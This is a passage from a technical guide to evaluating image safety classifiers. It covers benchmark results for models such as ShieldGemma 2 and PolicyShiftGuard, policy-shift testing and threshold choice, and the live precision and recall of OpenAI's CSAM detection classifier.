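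The researchers then ran ShieldGemma 2 on the images with its three default policies. An image passed if all three scores were below 0.5, and 55.5% of the images did. That sounds like a failure to detect more than half of the harm, but the model was built to find only some of these kinds of harm:

| Harm named by participants | Passed | Flagged | Covered by ShieldGemma 2's policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
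| Violent or graphic imagery | 49% | 51% | Yes |
| Stereotypes and bias | 50% | 50% | No |
| Other harm | 51% | 49% | Mostly not |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 56% | 44% | No |
| Sexually explicit imagery | 85% | 15% | Yes |

Stereotypes were the most common kind of harm in the collection, and ShieldGemma 2 has no policy against them. Passing such an image reflects a gap in its policies, which a buyer can fix only by adding a rule or another classifier. The violent and sexual images that passed may be real misses, but someone would have to check them against the wording of Google's policies first.

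It is also puzzling that ShieldGemma 2 flagged half of the images that participants had submitted for stereotypes, almost the same share as for violence, which it was trained to detect. Some of the stereotyped images may also have shown weapons or injuries, or ShieldGemma 2 may flag many of these generators' pictures whatever they show. The published analysis isn't enough to tell, because it includes no images that participants considered harmless. The pictures that participants saw but didn't submit would be a useful comparison group if someone first checked that they were harmless.

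Some of the harms can be recognized only by comparing the image with its prompt. Given the prompt "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", a generator drew a white man operating on a sheep. The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana, and the picture is offensive mainly because the user had asked for an Ewe surgeon. A request for the goddess Saraswati produced a figure with a guitar instead of her traditional instrument, the veena. Without the prompt, neither picture breaks ordinary content policies, so an image-only classifier can't be expected to flag them.

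Other harms are visible in the image, but recognising them takes local knowledge. Participants objected to a Hindu man eating beef in front of a statue of a god, people wearing sandals in a temple, and peacocks kept as pets, which is illegal in India. In a workshop in Nigeria, some objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of its association with witchcraft. A current general model might well recognise these scenes if the policy described them, but whoever writes the policy has to know to include them. This local knowledge is the main thing PLACES adds to the other external datasets.

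A company that gives its classifier the prompt as well as the image should also test it on prompts that mix languages as its users do. *Going PLACES* compared the verdicts of two text filters, Google's text-only ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on mixed-language prompts and their English translations. In one example, the verdict on "A man serving raw pork in a masjid" changed from safe to unsafe when "masjid" became "mosque". ShieldGemma passed the mixed-language originals of 39% of the prompts it flagged in English. It also flagged some originals whose translations it passed, so the overall share of prompts it flagged was similar, at 5.5% in English and 4.9% in the original. For Perspective API, the shares were 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing languages changed which prompts the filters flagged much more than how many, and only human labels could show which verdicts were right.

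### Running an external test

1. Pick each dataset to answer one question. To test new images under a familiar rule, look for a set with definitions close to the company's own. To test a weak category, use a single-subject set. For a new market, use images that people there collected or judged. The prompts in PLACES are public, so a company can run them through its own generator.
2. Ask the developer which datasets went into training, including the sources that larger collections drew on. Search for copies with perceptual hashes where the training images are available, and remove any matches from the test.
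3. Have two people relabel a few hundred images from each dataset under the company's policy, without seeing the classifier's answers. Keep the original labels as well. If the new labels differ often, the original score measures the wrong rule.
4. Count the safe images. If there are none, report recall and leave out F1 and accuracy. Then add harmless pictures of similar subjects, such as a chef with a knife for a weapons set or a rope swing for a hanging set, and calculate the false-positive rate on those.
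5. Fix the prompt, the threshold and the rule for counting a correct answer before looking at the results. Decide in particular whether a flag under the wrong category counts.
6. Run a current general model on the same images and on the classifier's home benchmark. If both models drop by about the same amount, the dataset is probably harder or labelled differently. If only the classifier drops, it probably depends on features of its training images.
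7. To compare two classifiers, count the images that only one of them got right. Suppose the first alone is right on b images and the second alone on c. The difference is convincing only if b and c differ by more than about 2√(b + c). With 20 and 12, they differ by 8, and the formula asks for more than 11.
8. Sort the unsafe images that the classifier passed into three piles: those its policy covers, those it doesn't cover, and those that are harmful only with their text. Only the first pile counts against the classifier's recall on its own policy, but all three show what the product would let through.
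9. Report every dataset separately, with its number of safe and unsafe images. If management wants one number, weight the datasets by how often each kind of image appears in the product, and state the weights.

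## Testing under a policy the model was not trained on

External datasets usually differ from the training data in both their images and their labelling policy, so either could cause a low score. To isolate the effect of the policy, researchers test a model on the same image under several policies. When the correct answer changes, a model that follows the written policy should change its answer too, while one that has only learned what usually counts as unsafe will keep giving the same answer.

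### One picture, five products

Take a textbook photograph of human genitals with printed anatomical labels. Song and colleagues wrote nudity rules for several kinds of product, which treat this picture differently:

| Product | Rule on exposed genitals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Family-safe service | Always block | Block |
| Lingerie shop | Always block | Block |
| Social network | Block unless it is art, a cultural custom or sport | Block |
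| Creative community | Block unless it is art or medical | Pass |
| Medical reference site | Block unless it is medical | Pass |

The lingerie shop and the medical site need opposite answers for the same image, so a classifier that takes only the image as input must be wrong for one of them.

### How PolicyShiftBench gets its labels

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues released in July 2026, has 2,000 cases built from only 265 images, each paired with seven or eight different prompts on average. Its 28 policies cover seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious taboos, private information, and text inside the image. Each prompt contains one policy per category, and the right answer is "unsafe" if the image breaks any of those seven policies.

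To produce the labels, three VLMs answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or serves as a medical illustration. The majority answer to each question became an attribute of the image, and each policy had a fixed rule that turned these attributes into a label. For example, the medical site's rule blocks an image if "exposed genitals or nipples" is true and "medical or educational" is false. The VLMs never judged whether an image was acceptable, so anyone who disputes a label can trace it to a particular attribute or rule.

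The cases form two splits of 1,000, each with 500 violations and 500 permitted images. The familiar split uses 16 policies that appear in the training data of PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own guard model. The held-out split uses 12 policies that are absent from that data.

### The Policy Shift Score

An ordinary F1 score treats the 2,000 cases as unrelated. The Policy Shift Score (PSS) instead measures whether a model changes its answer when it should. It groups the cases by image and category, then finds every flip pair in the group, meaning two prompts with opposite correct answers. A pair counts only if the model gets both answers right:

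s = flip pairs with both answers right / all flip pairs in the group

PSS = average of s over all groups that have a flip pair

In the example above, suppose the test covers every product except the medical site. Three policies block the photograph and one allows it, which makes three flip pairs. A model that always blocks gets three of the four answers right and has an F1 of 0.86, but it fails every pair, so s is 0. Another model wrongly allows the photograph under the social network's policy and gets the other three answers right. Its F1 is lower, at 0.80, but it succeeds on two of the three pairs, so s is 0.67. If a second image has a single flip pair and this model gets it right, its PSS over the two images is (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83.

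A model that answered each prompt at random would get both halves of a pair right 25% of the time. A score far below 25% therefore means the model tends to give the same answer about an image whatever the policy says.

### Most models barely react to the policy

These are averages over the two splits, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
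| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion parameters | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion | 73.8 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
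| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |
| *Every image flagged* | *50.0* | *66.7* | *0* |

F1 can be misleading here. The small Qwen2.5-VL model has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (61.0 against 57.8) but a much lower PSS (2.4 against 45.5). On the familiar split, its accuracy of 50.0% and F1 of 65.9% together imply that it flagged about 97% of both the violating and the permitted images.

On the held-out split, the model was more selective, flagging roughly 62% of violations and 58% of permitted images. Its PSS was 2.7%, compared with the roughly 26% expected if its answers to different prompts about the same image had been unrelated. The model flagged images based on whether they looked bad, and the policy had almost no effect on its answers.

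GPT-5.4 responds to the policy but is too lenient. Its scores imply that it caught only about 44% of violations while flagging about 9% of permitted images. *SingGuard*, which introduced a guard model of the same name, reports a similar pattern in a separate test of changed rules. The general model Qwen3-VL-8B flagged normally safe content only 38% of the time when a new rule banned it, but correctly passed normally unsafe content 74% of the time when the rules allowed it. A company whose rules are stricter than usual, such as the maker of a children's app, should therefore check recall especially carefully.

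Larger models do better, with Qwen2.5-VL's PSS rising from 4.8% at 7 billion parameters to 27.4% at 72 billion. Reasoning before answering also helps some general models. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's PSS from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. Newer versions, which may well follow policies better, have since replaced the three commercial models in the table.

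### Training on matched pairs

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples. In the prompts, they shuffled the order of the policies, their identifiers and the position of each category, and changed the expected answers to match. Without shuffling, a model could learn that the second rule is always about violence and ignore its wording. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, shuffling raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9%. But it lowered the model's PSS on held-out policies by 9.7 points, so shuffling alone didn't teach the model to adapt.

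The second stage used 1,908 matched pairs. Each pair has one image and two prompts, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. The team wrote 14 extra policies for this stage, none of which appears in either test split. Besides rewarding correct answers, training used a margin loss:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

Here s is the model's score for answering "unsafe", and m is the gap the developers want between the image's scores under the blocking and allowing policies. Suppose m is 1 and the model gives the image 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.6 under the allowing one. The gap is 0.4, so the loss is 0.6, and training pushes the scores apart until the gap reaches 1. A model that judges only the image gives it the same score under both policies, so its loss is always m.

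LlavaGuard and PerspectiveVision were also trained on images with opposite labels under different prompts, but each prompt was treated as a separate example. Comparing the prompts during training seems to matter a great deal. In Song and colleagues' second stage, training on extra examples near the policy boundary without the pair loss lowered the larger model's average F1 from 72.9% to 59.2%. With the pair loss, it rose from 72.9% to 76.9%.

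The second stage had mixed results. It raised the larger model's PSS on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4% but lowered its PSS on familiar ones from 83.1% to 73.8%. The smaller model's PSS on held-out policies fell from 52.2% to 50.5%, so the larger model is the better choice for buyers who need to apply new policies. It is still fast, at 0.16 seconds per image compared with about 6 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash.

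### What happens on held-out policies

PolicyShiftGuard's F1 drops sharply when the policies are new:

| Model | Familiar policies | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion | 85.6 | 47.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 |

The smaller PolicyShiftGuard missed nearly two-thirds of the violations under held-out policies. Some of the drop in score may come from harder cases, because Claude's score also fell. But Gemini's score rose, and Gemini beat the larger PolicyShiftGuard by seven points on the held-out split.

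One unusual policy accounts for much of the larger model's loss. It covers a bank's identity check, where users may upload only an identity document or a bank card. A passport is therefore allowed and a holiday photo is not, which is the reverse of a normal privacy policy. PolicyShiftGuard got 15.3% of these 150 cases right, compared with 51.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.0% for Gemini. Excluding them raises PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy on the held-out split from 69.9% to 79.5%, slightly above Gemini's 75.9% on the remaining cases. PolicyShiftGuard therefore handles new exceptions and stricter limits fairly well, but not a rule that reverses the usual logic.

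The PSS almost certainly leaves out this failure. The held-out split has only one privacy policy, and models that flag almost nothing got nearly all of its 150 cases wrong. Nearly all of those cases must therefore be violations, which leaves few or no flip pairs to score. So PolicyShiftGuard can have a PSS of 70.4% on held-out policies while failing one of them almost completely. A buyer should look at accuracy for each policy as well as the PSS.

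### SafeEditBench and the case for reinforcement learning

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, changed both the image and the policy. They used an image editor to turn unsafe pictures into safe ones that looked almost the same, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People then labelled 62 such pairs under five policies written by Gemini. The most permissive policy allows all the test images, while under the strictest, which bans even a kiss, 59% are unsafe. The resulting benchmark, SafeEditBench, scores models by F1 under every policy except the most permissive, where it uses accuracy because no image violates that policy.

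Piao and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning is the wrong way to teach a model to follow changing policies. The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* explains that fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers somebody else wrote, which can damage its existing knowledge. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, so it should disturb the model less and preserve its ability to follow instructions, including new policies.

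To test this, they trained a model on one policy at a time and measured it on all five. In this table, each cell gives the score on the policy used in training and then the mean on the other four:

| Policy used in training | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most permissive | 47.5; 49.8 | 100; 0 | 50.0; 48.1 |
| Second strictest | 70.9; 43.9 | 73.7; 44.2 | 75.2; 43.7 |
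| Strictest | 70.3; 44.1 | 84.4; 43.5 | 72.9; 42.6 |

The strongest support for their argument comes from the most permissive policy, under which every training answer was "safe". The fine-tuned model learned to call everything safe and failed on the other policies. Reinforcement learning avoided that failure but taught the model very little, since the model still wrongly flagged half the images under the policy it had trained on. In the other two rows, fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning on unfamiliar policies, and under the strictest policy it learned the new rule far better. Fine-tuning may be dangerous mainly when all the examples have the same answer.

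A second comparison is more favourable to reinforcement learning. QwenGuard is a fine-tuned guard model from LlavaGuard's developers. Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same training data to make a version of their own guard, SafeGuard-VL:

| Model | LlavaGuard's test set | SafeEditBench | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, before training | 57.1 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
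| QwenGuard | 84.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 71.8 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard learned the policy it was trained on best but became much worse on SafeEditBench and at general questions about images. It sometimes answered a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety report. SafeGuard-VL kept its general abilities but scored three points below the untrained model on SafeEditBench. Training it on edited image pairs raised its score to 49.4, less than a point above the untrained model, a difference that means little with so few images.

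Before any reinforcement learning, the full version of SafeGuard-VL learned to describe unsafe images in detail from about 100,000 pictures with rewritten captions. It scored 72.2% on UnsafeBench, but Piao and colleagues don't report its score on SafeEditBench. It is therefore unclear whether the version that does best on a fixed policy also adapts best to new ones.

PolicyShiftGuard started from the same base model as SafeGuard-VL but scored well above it on SafeEditBench, reaching 61.7 using supervised training with the pair loss. Song and colleagues also tried a version that reasoned before answering and used reinforcement learning in the second stage. Its average F1 on PolicyShiftBench was 64.6%, compared with 76.9% for the version that answers directly. In *SingGuard*'s own test, fine-tuning on varied policies raised accuracy from 64.7% to 70.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised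 it to 74.2%.

These results suggest that the variety of policies in the training data matters more than the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can add a few points and protects the model's general abilities, but it can't make up for training under a narrow set of rules.

### Harms that the policy doesn't list

A model that follows instructions should pass anything the policy doesn't forbid. That is right for a deliberate exception but risky when the policy's writers forgot something. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, trained a guard model to report such gaps. They randomly removed categories from the taxonomy in each prompt. If the correct category was missing, the model had to label the content unsafe, state that no listed category fitted, and propose a name for the missing one.

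Training rewarded the model for getting the safety verdict right and for recognising whether a listed category applied. If none did, the model could earn up to half a point more by suggesting a category name close in meaning to the real one. Software compared the suggested name with a list of synonyms, so "animal torture" could earn credit for "animal abuse". Human experts agreed with the software's ranking of two suggested names more than 80% of the time.

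For the test, Yu and colleagues removed half the categories from each taxonomy and gave the models unsafe content. These are the F1 scores for recognising that no listed category fits:

| Model | LlavaGuard's images | ProGuard's own images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1 | 48.4 |
| ProGuard, 3 billion parameters | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| ProGuard, 7 billion | 66.9 | 57.6 |

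The two older general models, especially Gemini, tended to assign unfamiliar harms to one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did better, but the scores are still low. If half of the images belonged to removed categories, a model that always answered "none of these" would have an F1 of 66.7%. Yu and colleagues don't report the actual share, so the true baseline could be higher or lower.

Naming the missing category was even harder. On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger ProGuard scored 6.0 on LlavaGuard's images and 18.8 on ProGuard's own images, while Gemini scored 13.3 on LlavaGuard's and 4.6 on ProGuard's. ProGuard apparently learned the vocabulary of its own taxonomy better than it learned to describe new harms in general.

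ProGuard is meant to report a harm that the policy doesn't list, whereas SingGuard and PolicyShiftGuard are meant to let it through. A company choosing an automatic filter needs one that lets unlisted harms through, because otherwise it will block things the company has chosen to allow. Reporting them is more useful when people review a sample of uploads, because a cluster of images marked "none of these" might reveal a missing rule.

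### How far to trust the labels

PolicyShiftBench's labels may be unreliable because they come from a vote of three VLMs. The models agreed unanimously on 97.5% of the attributes, but most attributes are easy to rule out, such as a licence plate in a photograph of lunch. They disagreed on the other 2.5%, an average of 1.3 attributes per image, and those may often be the ones that decide a borderline case. The vote also can't correct a mistake that all three models make.

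Song and colleagues had people check the labels in two ways. People who answered the cases without seeing the labels matched them 88% of the time on familiar policies and 90% on held-out ones. People who could see the label judged 95% of the cases reasonable. The 95% figure is probably too high, because these people saw the answer first. A fair guess is that 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong or debatable, and that careless reading explains the rest of the disagreement. Song and colleagues don't report the audit's size, and the reviewers came from inside the project.

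Some disagreement may come from the policies themselves. The social network's policy blocks exposed genitals unless the image is art, a cultural custom or sport, but its list of allowed content includes medical material. A careful person could therefore allow the anatomical photograph, but would lose a point because the rule in the code blocks it.

Label errors of this size can't explain the worst results. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, a perfect model would still get about 80% of flip pairs right, while Llama Guard 4 got 1.6%. The errors do make small differences between the top scores unreliable. People's PSS would be about 77% to 81% if their mistakes were independent, so PolicyShiftGuard's 73.8% and 79.0% on familiar policies may already be close to human performance. PolicyShiftGuard also has an advantage over the general models, because its training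 labels came from the same procedure as the test labels and it may have learned the voters' habits.

Benchmarks with more human involvement also show serious weaknesses. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied rules from the published policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok to 2,166 image-text pairs. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every case twice. Experts then decided every case where the labels disagreed and checked 300 of the unanimous ones.

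Lu and colleagues tested separate steps in reaching a verdict, rather than only the verdict itself. One step was working out how rules relate, for example whether an exception for raising awareness overrides a ban on violent images. The best of ten models had an average F1 of 64.8% across the types of relation, and some safety models scored below 7%. Another step was recognising when a case couldn't be decided without knowing the audience or purpose, and the best score was 64.5%. Many apparent failures to follow a policy may therefore start when a model misunderstands how the clauses fit together, or guesses when it should ask for context.

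People can apply a real policy consistently. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two researchers labelled posts under the rules of the social network Bluesky and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. A company with one or two policies could therefore realistically label a few hundred cases by hand instead of using model votes.

### Making a paired test for one product

A company can build a small version of PolicyShiftBench by choosing about 100 of its own images that are close to the limits of its policy, then writing a second policy that reverses the correct answer for each one. For a medical site, the second policy might remove the exception for anatomy. For a children's app, it might allow toy weapons that the real policy bans. Two people should label every image under both policies, and the company should drop any image whose answer doesn't change. Including one rule with reversed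 logic, like the bank's, also helps if the product might ever need one.

The model then classifies each image under both policies, in separate requests and in random order. With one flip pair per image, the PSS is the share of images for which both answers are right. With 100 images and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is too large to tell two good models apart but small enough to detect a model that ignores the policy.

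If the model blocks an image under both policies, it isn't applying the permission, so the company can try stating the exception next to the ban it limits. If the model allows the image under both, it isn't enforcing the restriction, and describing more concretely what to look for may help. If rewording doesn't change the answers, the company needs either a model trained on varied policies or its own matched pairs for fine-tuning.

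## Setting a threshold and judging a classifier in live use

A buyer who has tested a classifier on generated images, on other people's datasets and under a second policy still has to choose a threshold and measure how well the classifier works on real traffic. Both depend heavily on the share of uploads that are unsafe, which is usually far lower than in benchmarks.

### Precision when unsafe images are rare

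Let π be the prevalence (the share of images that are unsafe), r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The classifier correctly flags a share rπ of all images and wrongly flags a share f(1 − π), so:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than SafeVision or GPT-4o managed on UnsafeBench. With one million images a day, it would produce these results:

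| Unsafe share | Unsafe, caught | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 455,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |

If one upload in a thousand is unsafe, reviewers have 10,890 flags to check each day. At 30 seconds per image, that takes about 91 hours, or 15 people reviewing for six hours each, weekends included. They would find one unsafe image for every 12 they checked. If only one upload in 10,000 were unsafe, the team would need almost as many people to find a tenth as many unsafe images, because nearly all the flags come from safe images.

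The same formula is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × r / f

Here r/f is 90, so a flag raises the odds that an image is unsafe from 1:999 to about 1:11. Catching every unsafe image would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. The developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.09% to make half the flags correct at this prevalence.

Few benchmarks are large enough to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.09%. That takes more than 3,300 safe images without a single false flag, and UnsafeBench's test split has only about 1,200. A buyer with a lot of traffic will therefore have to measure the rate on its own uploads.

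### Choosing a threshold

When a classifier's scores are well calibrated, the best threshold depends only on how bad each kind of mistake is. Flagging an image that has a probability p of being unsafe makes sense if p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong flag). That gives:

threshold = cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If a team considers one missed unsafe image as bad as 20 wrong flags, it should flag every image with at least a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being unsafe.

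Calibrated scores become inaccurate when the prevalence of unsafe images changes, but a platform can correct them if unsafe images look the same in the old and new settings, and safe images do too. It multiplies the odds for each score by the new prevalence odds and divides by the old ones. For example, a classifier might move from user-reported images, a third of which are unsafe, to all uploads, where one in a thousand is. A score of 0.7 has odds of 2.33, and 2.33 × (1/999) / (1/2) is 0.0047. An image with that score now has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, instead of 70%.

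Developers often have little to guide them in choosing a threshold. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks whether a score above 50% for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. A reply complains that the moderation service doesn't return the cutoff it uses to flag content. Publishing the cutoff would help, but a developer would still have to look at images from their own product that score above and below it.

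A practical method is to divide the scores into bands and label a sample from each. Here are invented results for the classifier above, which has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% at a threshold of 0.3:

| Score | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe | Images to review per unsafe image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 500 | 25 | 95% | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 300 | 1,700 | 15% | 7 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 100 | 8,265 | 1.2% | 84 |
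| Below 0.3 | 100 | 989,010 | 0.01% | 9,891 |

Precision at the 0.3 threshold is 8.3%, but that average includes the easy cases with high scores. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 8,365 flags and catches only 100 more unsafe images. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if the team considers one miss at least as bad as 83 wrong flags.

With these figures, a product could automatically block everything above 0.95, send the 2,000 images between 0.6 and 0.95 to reviewers, and pass the rest. This would take three reviewers instead of 15. But recall would fall to 80% even if the reviewers made no mistakes, and the product would block 25 harmless images a day before anyone had looked at them.

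Automatic blocking is easiest to justify when it is easy to undo, for example when a product hides a picture until its owner appeals. In more serious cases, people should also check the classifier's high-confidence flags. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends human review of "high-confidence or high-severity signals". It also describes a Google classifier that gives each image a review priority. A team can review the highest-priority images first, in which case the number of reviewers effectively sets the threshold.

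Each category needs its own table, because prevalence and the consequences of errors differ. If sexual images make up 1% of uploads and hate symbols 0.01%, the same recall and false-positive rate will give a manageable queue for sexual images, but the queue for hate symbols will be nearly useless because a much larger share of it will be false positives.

### A classifier with published live results

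Developers rarely publish how their classifiers perform on live uploads. One exception is OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), released in November 2026. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers an offline evaluation on stored data and an online evaluation on live traffic. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, a partnership with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children let OpenAI train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases.

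OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. The company estimated that switching to the new one would cut the number of flags by 48% and still catch "roughly the same number" of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also said that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

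These figures are consistent. If the old tool flagged F images and T of them showed abuse, its precision was T/F. The new classifier's precision is then:

T / (0.52F) = 1.92 × T/F

The doubling is therefore the same improvement as the 48% reduction, stated another way. It also doesn't show how high precision was, since precision could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%. The old tool's precision can't have been much above 52%, though, or the new tool's would exceed 100%. So roughly half or more of the old tool's flags must have been wrong or unconfirmed.

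The new classifier may spare reviewers more wasted work than the 48% drop in total flags suggests. If 200 of every 1,000 old flags were correct, the new classifier would produce 520 flags, including the same 200 correct ones, so wrong flags would fall from 800 to 320, a drop of 60%.

Finding "roughly the same number" of abusive images means the new tool's recall is about the same as the old one's, which may have been low. The two tools may also have found partly different images, in which case running both would catch more than either alone. A buyer may not get the same 48% saving, because that figure depends on OpenAI's uploads and on how good its old tool was.

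### Why live precision differs from stored-data precision

According to ROOST, the model card explains why precision can differ greatly between a stored test set and real traffic. The largest reason is probably a difference in prevalence, which a buyer can adjust for by calculating precision from the stored test's recall and false-positive rate and the prevalence in their own traffic.

That adjustment assumes that the two rates stay the same, but they may change. Developers choose the safe images in a stored test set, whereas a live classifier receives whatever people upload, including family beach photographs and medical pictures. A parenting forum could therefore have a much higher false-positive rate than a site for car enthusiasts.

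Other parts of a safety system also change what reaches the classifier. Suppose hash matching runs first and removes 600 of the 1,000 unsafe images in a day's million uploads. The classifier then catches 360 of the remaining 400 and still flags 9,990 safe images, so its precision drops from 8.3% to 3.5%. This drop is not a reason to replace the classifier, because the whole system now catches 960 unsafe images instead of 900. Recall may also fall if new images are harder to recognise than those already known to the hash matcher.

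Repeated uploads can affect live results too. If one user posts the same picture 50 times, this can count as 50 correct flags or one. Stored test sets usually contain each image only once, so a buyer should ask whether a live figure includes repeats.

Precision measured in live use depends on what reviewers can confirm. They may be unable to tell whether the person in a picture is 17 or 19, and so leave the flag unconfirmed. The share of flags that reviewers confirm can therefore be lower than the share that are correct.

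A correct flag also doesn't establish that the account's owner did anything wrong. *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes cases from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2024 in which hijackers took over social media accounts and posted abuse material, which automated systems then flagged. Prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong, but someone had to read each case first. The unit has 13 prosecutors for this work. If the software was right about the images, its precision in these cases was 100% for images but zero for identifying offenders.

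### Why live recall is hard to know

Reviewers see the images a classifier flags, so they can measure precision mostly by recording their decisions. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the unsafe images the classifier passed, which are mixed in with a huge number of safe ones.

In the banded example, a threshold of 0.6 catches 800 of the 1,000 unsafe images. To estimate how many it misses, a team could label 1,000 of the 8,365 images that scored between 0.3 and 0.6. It would find about 12 unsafe images, which suggests about 100 in the whole band. It might then label 5,000 of the 989,110 images below 0.3 and, more likely than not, find no unsafe ones. But that result would still be compatible with an unsafe rate of 0.06%, or 593 missed images.

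Recall could therefore be anywhere from 54% (800/1,493) to 89% (800/900). This range is wide for 6,000 labels, and it excludes the uncertainty in the 0.3 to 0.6 band. Sampling is still useful because it can reveal a large group of misses that nobody suspected, such as paintings or a new hate symbol.

A second classifier provides another estimate. If one finds n₁ unsafe images, the other finds n₂ and both find m of the same ones, the total is roughly:

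N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose two classifiers each find 300 unsafe images, and 240 of these are found by both. The estimated total number of unsafe images is 300 × 300 / 240 = 375, so each classifier has an estimated recall of 80%. This formula is accurate only if the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same images, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high.

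Recall is even harder to measure for abuse material, because companies generally can't collect such images to build a test set. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) proposes closed test servers. A trusted organisation would hold a set of verified images, run developers' models on it, and return results by content type and by group without giving anyone access to the images. This would allow fair comparisons between classifiers, though each platform's live recall would still depend on its own uploads. OpenAI's model card also calls for independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

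The number of reports to hotlines doesn't measure a classifier's recall. ROOST points out that this number reflects how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. If a company's reports double after it installs a new classifier, recall may have improved, or users may have uploaded more abuse material.

### What three early partners found

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result from each:

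| Company | Result | Closest standard measure |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision above a high threshold |
| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | None, because it counts actions against accounts |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of image |

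fal's 72% precision covers only high-confidence flags, so it doesn't show that the classifier works three times as well at fal as at invideo AI. If a fifth of fal's flags had high confidence and only 10% of the rest were correct, its overall precision would be 22%, close to invideo AI's one in four.

invideo AI's figure also depends on its rules for banning people. A reviewer may agree with a flag but give a warning, or suspect that someone hijacked the account. One case may contain many images, too. SafetyKit's 90% gives no indication of how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged, and a buyer can't combine it with fal's 72% to calculate F1, because the two companies used different images and probably different thresholds.

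These results show a buyer that the classifier found real abuse material on services other than OpenAI's own. They are weak evidence of how well it would work on any particular site, especially without the number of cases behind each percentage.

### Recall by group

The model card also gives results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the child abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black.

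An overall score can hide a gap like this. If images tagged as Black made up 5% of a test set and recall on the rest were 88%, overall recall would be 86.7%, only 1.3 points lower.

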